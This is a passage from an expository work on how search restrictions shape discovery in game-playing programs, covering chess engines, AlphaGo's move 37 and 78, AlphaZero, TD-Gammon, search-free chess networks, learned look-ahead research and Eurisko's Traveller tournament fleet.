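This difference persuaded some programmers that reductions hardly count as selective search. In the forum thread *Full-width means never having to say you're sorry* (2007), Dann Corbit argued that reductions only delay a full search, since a deep enough search eventually covers everything. In *Forty five years ago*, sje argued nearly the opposite, that a modern program with many extensions and reductions is not so different from an old type B program. It uses simple rules to limit the depth of its search, while the older programs limited the width. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one fits a given move depends on the search budget, as with other soft restrictions.

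The same question makes it hard to say how selective the strongest engines of 2025 and 2026 are. *Lesson 17A Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026), a teaching paper, describes modern engines as reconciling Shannon's two approaches. The Chess Programming Wiki puts most current programs closer to type A, with some features of type B. Stockfish, whose source code is public, considers every legal move in the current position. Deeper in the tree it uses null-move pruning and late-move reductions, and near the end of a line it skips some late moves altogether.

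Rough arithmetic suggests that Stockfish leaves out a very large part of the search tree. Even with ideal move ordering, a full-width alpha-beta search to 20 ply would need to score about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> final positions, again assuming 30 moves per position. That would take about 137 days at 100 million positions per second. Stockfish reports depths of more than 20 ply within seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. It safely avoids some of the work by recognising positions it has already searched, but much of the remaining reduction comes from dropping lines or cutting them short.

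Modern selection therefore tends to help engines make discoveries, whereas Bernstein's tended to hinder them. An engine that spends less time on unlikely moves can look further along the others, where it may find combinations that a full-width search would never have reached. Christophe Theron, who wrote the engine Tiger, argued in the 2007 thread that this advantage grows with the power of the computer. He thought a selective search that beats full-width search at three or four ply would beat it by much more at 20 or 30.

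## Learned guidance instead of fixed rules: AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The plausible-move generators of early chess programs followed rules written by programmers, and the search never examined a move that those rules rejected. AlphaGo instead narrowed its search with move probabilities learned from human games. An unlikely move stayed in the tree, and the search could still examine it given enough time.

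This guidance made the program much stronger. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a rating of 2,890 for a single-machine version of AlphaGo, and 2,077 when a simpler guide based on small patterns of stones replaced the policy network. It also reports that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its 2015 match against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov.

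### How the policy network steers the search

At every position a simulation passes through, AlphaGo scores the legal moves and follows the one with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's value, the average result of the simulations that have tried it, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it. *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of visits to the move, and *c* is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5 for the match with Fan Hui. The second part of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior, shrinks each time the search tries the move, and grows slowly when the search tries other moves instead.

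AlphaGo judged a new position at the edge of the tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a game that a small, fast network played from there to the end. It used this average to update *Q* for every move on the path to that position.

Suppose the best move found so far has a value of 0.50 (a 75 percent chance of winning), and ignore its bonus. An unvisited move with a starting value of 0 gets its first visit when its bonus reaches 0.50. If its prior is 0.01, the bonus is 5 × 0.01 × √*N*, which reaches 0.50 after 100 simulations. If its prior is 0.0001, this takes a million simulations. The number of simulations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the prior, so a prior 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as many.

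If the favourite has a prior of 0.5 and has received all the visits so far, including its bonus lengthens the shorter wait to about 190 simulations. The longer wait grows by only about 1 percent.

The starting value of unvisited moves also matters a great deal. AlphaGo Zero sets it to 0, the value of an even game, but a programmer could choose another number.

| Starting value of an unvisited move | First visit with prior 0.01 | First visit with prior 0.0001 |
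|---|---|---|
| −1 (a certain loss) | 900 simulations | 9,000,000 |
| 0 (an even game) | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.4 (slightly worse than the favourite) | 4 | 40,000 |

When unvisited moves start with a value of 0, the restriction also depends on who is winning. If the best known move has a value of −0.3, every unvisited move starts with a higher value, so the simulations spread over many moves. The program therefore searches more widely when it is behind than when it is ahead, even with the same settings.

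The search may try a move once and not return to it, depending on the result. The search first tries the move with a prior of 0.01 after 100 simulations, and that visit halves the move's bonus to about 0.25. If the result is 0.60, the move scores 0.85 and the search tries it again immediately. After nine good visits the bonus has fallen to about 0.05, but by then the move's value is enough to keep its score the highest. If the first result is only 0.10, as it might be for a sacrifice that pays off much later, the move scores 0.35 and the search doesn't try it again until about simulation 256.

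A good move found late in the search also has to receive more visits than any other move before the program will play it. AlphaGo reduced this problem by searching longer when the most visited move did not also have the highest value.

With the numbers above, a search of 1,600 simulations never tries a move with a prior below 0.0025 (1 in 400), so the restriction is effectively absolute for those moves. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, found no guarantee in the 2016 paper that the value network would evaluate every legal move at least once.

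### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down toward the edge. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, says in recollections reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line.

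*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He went on to lose the game. The move also surprised the people who built the program. Marc Lanctot, who watched with coworkers in DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that he and his coworkers spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be.

Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. This is relevant to the search because its priors came from a network trained to predict human moves. DeepMind had trained two policy networks. The first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on an internet server, and predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. The second began as a copy of the first and improved through self-play until it won more than 80 percent of its games against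 the first.

The later AlphaGo Zero paper briefly describes AlphaGo's two policy networks as one network that DeepMind trained and then refined. In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues state that the search took its priors from the first, weaker network because AlphaGo played better that way. They suggest this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the second network, refined through self-play, concentrates on a single best one. The second network played the games from which the value network learned.

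The version that beat Lee had larger networks, and its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. DeepMind lists no change in the source of the priors. AlphaGo's search was therefore tied quite closely to human habits when it chose move 37. The network that supplied the priors had learned only to imitate people, and it probably rated the move as one people almost never play.

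The move's value must have outweighed its low prior. Bailey argues that this value came from the value network, and so from self-play, because the fast network that played games out had also learned from human moves. This is likely but not certain, because the fast network could still play sensibly after move 37 even if it would never choose that move, and those games might have gone well for AlphaGo.

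The worked example can't show how many simulations the search needed to find the move, because that number is very sensitive to the prior, and AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them. A move rated at 1 in 10,000 therefore did not enter the formula as exactly 0.0001.

### Move 78

Lee came from behind to win the fourth game after playing a move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's next move, 79, was a mistake, but that the program didn't detect the problem until move 87. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that he also said the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79.

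The low prior alone may not fully explain the loss. AlphaGo used the same network to predict Lee's moves as to choose its own, so it had probably spent few simulations on move 78 before Lee played it. After each move, the program kept only the part of the search tree below that move, so it would have had little to keep after move 78.

But AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when Lee's move 78 was already on the board and every simulation started from a position that included it. A low prior for move 78 can explain why the program was unprepared, but not why it then chose the wrong reply or why its evaluation stayed high for another eight moves.

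Hassabis said after the game that the DeepMind team was not yet sure what had happened, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. In June 2016, Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, offered two possible causes in a talk at Leiden University, according to a listener's notes in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover. Either the answer was too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or the value network had a weakness because it might have been trained on too few similar positions. Huang put question marks after both, and said that the latest version answered the move correctly. The listener's impression was that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program for longer.

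Both of Huang's possible causes involve the same methods that produced move 37. AlphaGo examined few lines and used learned estimates to decide which to search further. In the second game, an estimate was good enough for AlphaGo to choose move 37 even though the prior had rated it unlikely. In the fourth, either the estimates were wrong or the simulations did not go deep enough to correct them.

The prior measured only how likely a human was to play a move, so it could not have been used to distinguish these cases in advance. It gave about the same rating to move 37, AlphaGo's best-known discovery, and move 78, the move that beat it. Tightening the restriction, for example by lowering *c*, would have made both moves harder to find, leaving AlphaGo less likely to play move 37 and even less prepared for move 78.

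### Corner patterns without human examples

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. It also dropped a rule that every earlier Go program had used, which prohibited a player from filling its own eyes. An eye is an empty point that a group of stones surrounds and usually needs to survive. AlphaGo Zero could play any legal move, including filling its own eyes, and had to learn to avoid doing so.

Its search still depended on priors, which created a difficulty for training. If the network gave a good move almost no probability, the search would ignore the move and the network would never learn that it was good. DeepMind therefore added random noise to the priors at the start of each search during self-play:

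prior = 0.75 × network's probability + 0.25 × noise

The noise is different each time, and most of it falls on a few moves. If a move with a prior of almost 0 receives a fifth of the noise, its prior rises to 0.05. With the numbers used earlier, the search would then try the move after four simulations. If the move turns out well, the search visits it more often, and training raises the network's probability for it.

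AlphaGo's human-based priors stayed the same however many games it played, whereas AlphaGo Zero used what it discovered to update the neural network that narrowed its later searches. Such updates can make a restriction very different from the one its designers started with.

DeepMind tracked AlphaGo Zero's learning through joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. Over three days of training, the program found five joseki that human professionals use. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move, and after 47 hours it favoured an invasion at the 3-3 point, which professionals also play. It later came to prefer a variation of this invasion that professionals had not known.

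A comparison in the same paper suggests that the program was moving away from human play in general. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. That network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero was also slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

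The human examples may have held AlphaGo back, though the match results don't isolate their effect. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, but it also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same network design and learning method, but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. But Master also differed in using hand-designed inputs and playing games out to the end.

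### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In chess, AlphaZero searched much more narrowly than Stockfish. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final 2018 paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, while the 2016 version of Stockfish examined about 60 million, roughly a thousand times as many. The 2017 preprint gives 80,000 and 70 million, a similar ratio.

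AlphaZero won 155 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. With a thirtieth of the time, it lost, according to chess24. AlphaZero's narrow search still had to examine some minimum number of positions to win, but that number was very small for a chess engine.

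Positions per second don't measure computing power, however, because a large neural network needs far more calculation to judge a position than Stockfish's hand-built formula did. AlphaZero also ran on four of Google's specialised chips, which Stockfish could not have used. The match shows that an engine can play extremely well while looking at few positions, but not that AlphaZero did less computation.

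Strong players found AlphaZero's style new. In DeepMind's announcement of the results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler compares its games to "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". It often gave up pieces early for an advantage that took many moves to appear. In shogi, it moved its king to the centre of the board, which the champion Yoshiharu Habu said went against the theory of the game.

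DeepMind selected these comments for its own announcement, and Sadler was about to publish a book on AlphaZero's games. None of the people quoted had counted the new ideas in AlphaZero's and Stockfish's play. Much of AlphaZero's chess was also familiar. In training, it independently found the 12 most popular human openings and played them often. Still, the experts were comparing it with engines they knew well, and they were struck by its willingness to sacrifice, which those engines lacked. Stockfish was not the more surprising player, even though its search was a thousand times broader.

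### Did the new ideas come from training?

A supporter of restriction could object that AlphaZero's search during a match was narrow only because a huge search had already taken place in training. On this view, training produced the strategies and the search against Stockfish merely retrieved them, so the match provides little evidence about what a restricted search can discover.

The amount of training was huge. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is nearly a billion searches and about 1.6 trillion simulations. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate its training games and four to play its matches. Move 37 also supports the objection, if Bailey is right that its high value came from self-play.

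But each search during training was small. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each training move, while in a match it examined about 75 times that many positions every second. Limiting every search to 800 simulations per move would therefore not have changed its training. The ideas came from repeating a small search hundreds of millions of times and keeping what worked. Dharna and colleagues quote Silver describing this as a long series of "micro discoveries", each building on the ones before.

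Search during play could also change which move the program chose. Silver and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaZero's 30th move in one of the games against Stockfish, showing the search tree after 100 simulations, 1,000 and so on up to a million. The program considered pushing its c-pawn but eventually pushed its d-pawn. AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search than without it, which suggests that such changes were often improvements.

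DeepMind measured how much search added to playing strength, but not how much it added to the novelty of the moves. Researchers could test this by giving the same trained network different search budgets and asking experts how many of its moves they had never seen before, without telling them which budget produced which moves.

The objection is therefore right about where many of the ideas came from, but it doesn't help the case for restriction. Limiting the search before each move doesn't limit what the system learned earlier, so the restriction doesn't cover everything behind the system's behaviour. Limiting each search in training isn't enough either if the results accumulate. A designer who wanted to prevent new strategies would have to limit the total amount of training or what the networks could learn from it. AlphaGo's human-based priors limited what one of its networks could learn,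 but the value network went on learning from self-play, and it probably supplied the reason to play move 37.

### What human players learned

A strategy stops being unexpected once experts have studied it. Silver says that Go players now regard move 37 as a reasonable idea, and that top players have adopted AlphaGo Zero's corner patterns. Lanctot points to a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players have improved because of the creative moves of superhuman programs. In chess, Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, in work published in 2025.

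The improvement among Go players in these studies suggests that at least some of the engines' new ideas were not lucky oddities but sound enough for humans to use against each other. A trick that works only because one opponent is unprepared would not make players better in general.

Long study has not made the engines predictable, though. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, an open-source program descended from the AlphaZero approach. Shin practises with AI for more than 10 hours a day. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, 37.5 percent of his moves match an AI's recommendation, compared with an average of 28.5 percent.

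KataGo's search was fairly limited in the match. It ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Shin also had a two-stone handicap in his favour. Even so, after losing the first game, he said the third move had taken him completely by surprise and made all his preparation useless. He then won the next two games and the match, as the Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

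## Shallow search and no search at all

AlphaGo and AlphaZero examined few moves but could follow the promising ones a long way. Other programs have looked only a few ply ahead, and some recent chess networks choose a move without examining any continuation. Unexpected play has also come from programs that search little. A depth limit has caused some very strange moves, and programs with almost no search have changed how experts play.

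### The horizon effect

Early chess programs that were about to lose a piece sometimes gave away other material for nothing. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, attributed this to what he called the horizon effect. He traced the effect to how the evaluation function interacts with the rule for ending the search. If a program sees a loss just within its depth limit, it can improve its score by delaying the loss until it falls outside the search.

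Most programs reduced this problem by following captures beyond the normal depth until no worthwhile captures remained. Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), shows how a program can still go wrong. In his example, the normal search is three ply deep and a black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then advances a pawn to c4 and traps it. The program finds this line and searches for a better move.

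The program finds the pawn move e5, which attacks a black knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the three ply. The program checks for captures, finds none that wins the bishop, and treats the bishop as safe. Black can still trap it by advancing a pawn to c4, but that isn't a capture and comes one ply too late for the normal search.

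On Shannon's scale, the program calculates a loss of 1 point instead of 3. On its next turn, its search finds the threat again, and it may give up a rook for a bishop, losing 2 points, to gain another delay. When the first bishop is finally captured, White has lost about 6 points instead of 3, ignoring any pawn the bishop takes on the way. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and turn a large lead into a hopeless position.

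Such a sacrifice could look to a spectator just like Kaissa's rook move in Toronto. It takes a deeper search to see that Kaissa's move prevented a mate, while the pawn move in Berliner's example saves nothing.

A depth limit can also make a program settle for a small gain when a larger one is available. In another of Berliner's examples, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search finds that advancing it will win a knight for the pawn, so the program advances it at once. A slower bishop manoeuvre would have forced the pawn through to become a queen, but the promotion lies beyond the three-ply limit.

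As a partial remedy, Greenblatt's program and the Northwestern program searched each new best line two ply further to check that the advantage was real. According to Berliner, this exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two or more, and simply searching deeper has the same weakness. His program CAPS-II had no fixed depth limit and regularly searched ten ply ahead, compared with five for the best programs of the time. It solved many tactical problems but played poor chess overall.

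An opponent who knew about the horizon effect could exploit it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, describes a position in which White can capture a trapped knight but will then lose to Black's pawns. Playing against a popular chess computer of the time, Friedel moved the white king away from the knight instead. The computer examined the winning move, found that the king could return and take the knight, and gave up a pawn to delay the capture. It later gave up another pawn, and the game ended in a draw.

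Friedel explains that the trick depended on distance. If the white king had stayed beside the knight, the computer would have calculated that the knight was lost anyway and gone on to win. A designer who understands the horizon effect can therefore predict what kind of mistake a depth limit will cause, but needs to know a lot about the position to predict when the mistake will happen.

### TD-Gammon and the backgammon opening

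In backgammon, a shallow search produced discoveries. Each ply has several hundred branches, because there are 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal plays each. This made deep search impractical for TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the program's neural network, which scores the position after each legal play. During training, the program chose the play with the highest score. From version 2.0, it searched two ply in its games against humans, and Tesauro proposed three ply as a future improvement.

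The network learned by self-play from random settings. After each move, training adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, by this rule:

change in weights = *α* × (*Y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *Y*<sub>*t*</sub>) × Σ *λ*<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> ∇*Y*<sub>*k*</sub>

*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the network's estimate of the result at step *t*, and the small constant *α* sets the speed of learning. The sum runs over all steps *k* from the start of the game to step *t*, and ∇*Y*<sub>*k*</sub> is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for step *k* fastest. The constant *λ*, between 0 and 1, controls how much of each correction reaches earlier positions.

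For example, suppose the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move. The first estimate was probably too low, so training raises it. If *λ* is 0.5, training corrects the estimate one position earlier half as strongly, and the estimate two positions earlier a quarter as strongly. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The program therefore learns about consequences many moves away without searching that far.

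After training on 200,000 games, a network that received only the pieces' positions was about as strong as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from human experts' games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs made the new program much stronger. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

TD-Gammon also changed how experts played the opening. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played the rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", moving one piece to a valuable point where the opponent might hit it. TD-Gammon rated it better to split the two pieces furthest from home. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis in which the program had played out both choices many times with different dice, and splitting did better. A few top players tried it and won tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared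 from tournaments.

The analysis was not fully independent, because TD-Gammon played both sides to test the play it preferred. The tournament results are better evidence that the idea worked against humans, although Tesauro gives no figures for them. TD-Gammon also improved on a play from the final of the 1988 World Cup that three world-class commentators had approved at the time. By its own analysis, its alternative was worth nearly a tenth of a point more.

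The shallow search limited the program mainly in positions that required exact calculation. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, thought that its judgement in complex positions was far better than his own, but that humans could often beat it in technical endings by working out the moves. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to remove many of these errors.

TD-Gammon shows that an evaluation function can store a strategy that a very shallow search can play. It doesn't show that this works equally well in every game. Tesauro thought backgammon was unusually suitable because the dice exposed the program to varied positions, and because small changes in the position usually change the chance of winning only slightly. He expected chess and Go to be harder.

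### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested this approach in chess on a large scale in 2024. They trained a network on 15.3 billion move scores from Stockfish, which a single copy of the engine would have needed about 24 years to produce. The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

The player's blitz rating on Lichess was 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. These ratings are clearly not on the same scale, because they belong to the same player, and on a single scale a player rated 2895 would score about 97 percent against one rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also used the second figure to set the scale of their engine tournament, so the tournament rating of 2299 is not a separate measurement.

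Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Humans often resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to make mistakes. Humans and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Finally, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

The network had particular trouble with winning positions. Its training data gave every forced mate the same score of 100 percent, so it wasn't trained to prefer a quick mate to a slow one. In one game, a smaller version began a mate in five when it had a mate in three. Because the network didn't carry a plan from one move to the next, it could keep switching between winning lines until the game was a draw. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them appeared to be winning,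 so the player with "no search" had some help from an engine that searches.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger network, which the Leela Chess Zero project uses in its engine. It was trained on games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions for each move. Its rating is 2374 when it plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability after a single pass through the network, and 2466 when it scores the position after each legal move, which is a one-ply search. The rating scale again depends on the figure of 2299 for the earlier player.

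In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, an August study of the same network, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling it a grandmaster, the label used in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They point out that the results against humans for networks of this kind come from online blitz, apart from five games against an opponent rated 2100. Nobody has tested them at the slower speeds of tournament chess. "Master" is a safer label, and it still means a player far stronger than most humans.

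Miłosz and colleagues also measured how often the network finds a forced mate when it plays without search. A mate in *N* moves takes 2*N* − 1 ply, so a plain search would have to look that far ahead to prove it.

| Forced mate | Ply needed to prove it | Solved by the network |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| In 2 | 3 | 98.8% |
| In 3 | 5 | 92.6% |
| In 4 | 7 | 77.2% |
| In 5 | 9 | 58.0% |

A full-width search to five ply would find every mate in three but could not prove a mate in four. The network becomes less reliable as the mate gets longer, but it has no fixed depth beyond which it will miss every mate. A designer therefore can't tell from the absence of search how far ahead the network's moves can be effective.

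These results measure playing strength rather than novelty, since each puzzle already has a known solution. Ruoss and colleagues see imitation as a safety advantage, because it needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a player much better than that teacher. Consistent with this, their network had a lower tournament rating (2299) than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data (2711).

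The argument depends on which teacher the network imitates and on training ending with imitation. A network that imitates a superhuman engine could still surprise human experts, and self-play can improve it further. Miłosz and colleagues continued training their network on games in which neither side searched. In their main version, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent and the network's rating rose by about 12 points, with an uncertainty of about 8. The gain was small, but neither the extra training nor play required search.

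### Looking ahead inside the network

A network might solve these puzzles by recognising patterns or by working out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs that an earlier Leela network works out future moves. That network has 15 layers, and each computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every square of the board.

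Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White's rook mates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

They tested this by making a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that would alter the network's choice of move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. Replacing the activations for the square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, the average reduction was enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 percent. Only the square of the first move and the square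 they had altered mattered nearly as much.

They also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in it to zero lowered the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 percent or less. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple program that uses the network's activations to predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply. It was right 92 percent of the time.

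A probe can find information that the network never uses, but the first two experiments changed the network's choice. Together, the three results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that it had solved, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to longer lines. He found information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move because the count includes both players. The probe was much less accurate at this distance, though still better than on an untrained network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit. The effects also varied greatly with the type of position.

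Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one continuation. This is far from the full tree search of an ordinary engine, but it means that removing the search program does not remove all look-ahead, because training can build some into the network. A limit on the number of positions the engine examines would not apply to this look-ahead.

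### Solutions that the network rejects

The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) calculated which move the same network would choose if processing stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network would have chosen the correct move at a middle layer but chose a different one in its final output.

They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and requiring the network to continue correctly after the right first move. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgotten puzzles were not rare. About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3 percent, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move (not a check, capture or other forcing move).

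Look-ahead still appeared to work in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, the square of the player's later move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

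Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to play cautiously, protecting its king and avoiding threats. To measure this, they calculated how much each legal move would change a feature such as king safety. For each layer, they then averaged these changes, weighted by the probability the layer gave each move. For example, if a layer gives a 60 percent probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40 percent to one that reduces it by 10, the average is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. The later layers increasingly favoured safer play.

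They then changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, adding 519 solutions and losing 129. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the wrong choices, but caution may not be the whole explanation. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so the change did more than restore rejected answers. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but tested the cause in only one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a possible case in the newer network, which gave a mate in one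 a probability of 28.8 percent and another check 35.8 percent, apparently because it put too much weight on defence. Such misses are very rare in that network, which scores 99.9 percent on mates in one.

The training did not explicitly encourage caution in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to produce training targets, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. They think the network learned caution from ordinary games, where it usually helps, and applied it to unusual positions where it doesn't. Removing the final layer would be a poor remedy, since stopping one layer early lowers the network's rating from 2268 to 1670. Training for puzzles alone can also do harm. In Miłosz and colleagues' experiments, it raised puzzle accuracy to 96.8 percent but lowered the newer network's rating by about 258 points.

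A learned preference can keep a program from playing bold moves even when its internal calculations have found them, which is partly encouraging for supporters of restriction. But someone who looked only at the network's chosen moves would underestimate what it can find, and looking only for signs of look-ahead would lead them to overestimate how often it plays such moves.

The preference is also a soft restriction. The full Leela engine recovered the forgotten solutions when it searched enough, without any change to the network, although the final layer's bias toward cautious moves slowed it down. Further training can also recover some rejected moves. Miłosz and colleagues found that the correct move was the network's second choice in 71 percent of its failures, and that their training could make such moves the first choice. The training recovered none of the solutions to which the original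 network had given a probability below about 5 percent.

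## Forbidding actions and changing the rules

The cautious chess network could return to a rejected sacrifice once it had more search or more training, but a program under a hard ban can't return to the forbidden action. The designer knows exactly which action the ban removes, but it is harder to predict what the program will do instead. For example, in the early 1980s the organisers of a science-fiction wargame tournament changed their rules after a computer-designed fleet won, and a second computer-designed fleet won the next year.

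### Eurisko's fleet

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built a program called Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. In 1981 he used it to enter Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 warships, and the fleets fight. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat estimated that each ship required about 50 design choices, with around ten options for each. That gives about 10<sup>50</sup> combinations for a single ship, more than the 10<sup>43</sup> entries in Shannon's imaginary table of chess moves.

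Eurisko used the rulebooks, which ran to more than 100 pages, as a hard restriction and discarded illegal fleets before testing them. It started from a conventional fleet that Lenat supplied, altered it, and simulated battles between the old and new versions. After each battle it compared the two fleets, proposed rules that might explain the result, and used the best of these to guide further changes. Its designs soon shifted towards more, smaller ships with thicker armour.

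The game's designers had also looked for the best fleet. They used linear programming, a standard method of optimising under constraints, and concluded that a player should build about 20 huge ships, which most entrants did. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15, and after four exchanges Eurisko had 46 ships and its opponent had one.

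The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko had found the idea by accident in a simulated battle, when the enemy kept missing the only surviving ship, a lifeboat. If the rest of the fleet was losing, this ship could face the enemy alone while the others withdrew for repairs and then began the battle again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

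Other features exploited details of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat, who had never played the game before he won the 1981 tournament, divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko". Eurisko ran for about 1,300 hours, and after every 12 hours or so Lenat removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some it had underrated and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

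Most of the story rests on Lenat's word, but a draft of new tournament rules supports parts of it. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, writes that "rocks" had won in 1981 instead of the sleek warships many people expected, and names the nuclear missile as the best weapon. He also complains about ships that were impossible to hit and unrealistically fast repairs. The draft survives among Lenat's Stanford files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes the rediscovery of those files. Housman's draft doesn't mention Eurisko, and some of the complaints probably concerned human players too. Lenat reports that a similar but less extreme fleet came second, so at least one other entrant had found part of the same strategy.

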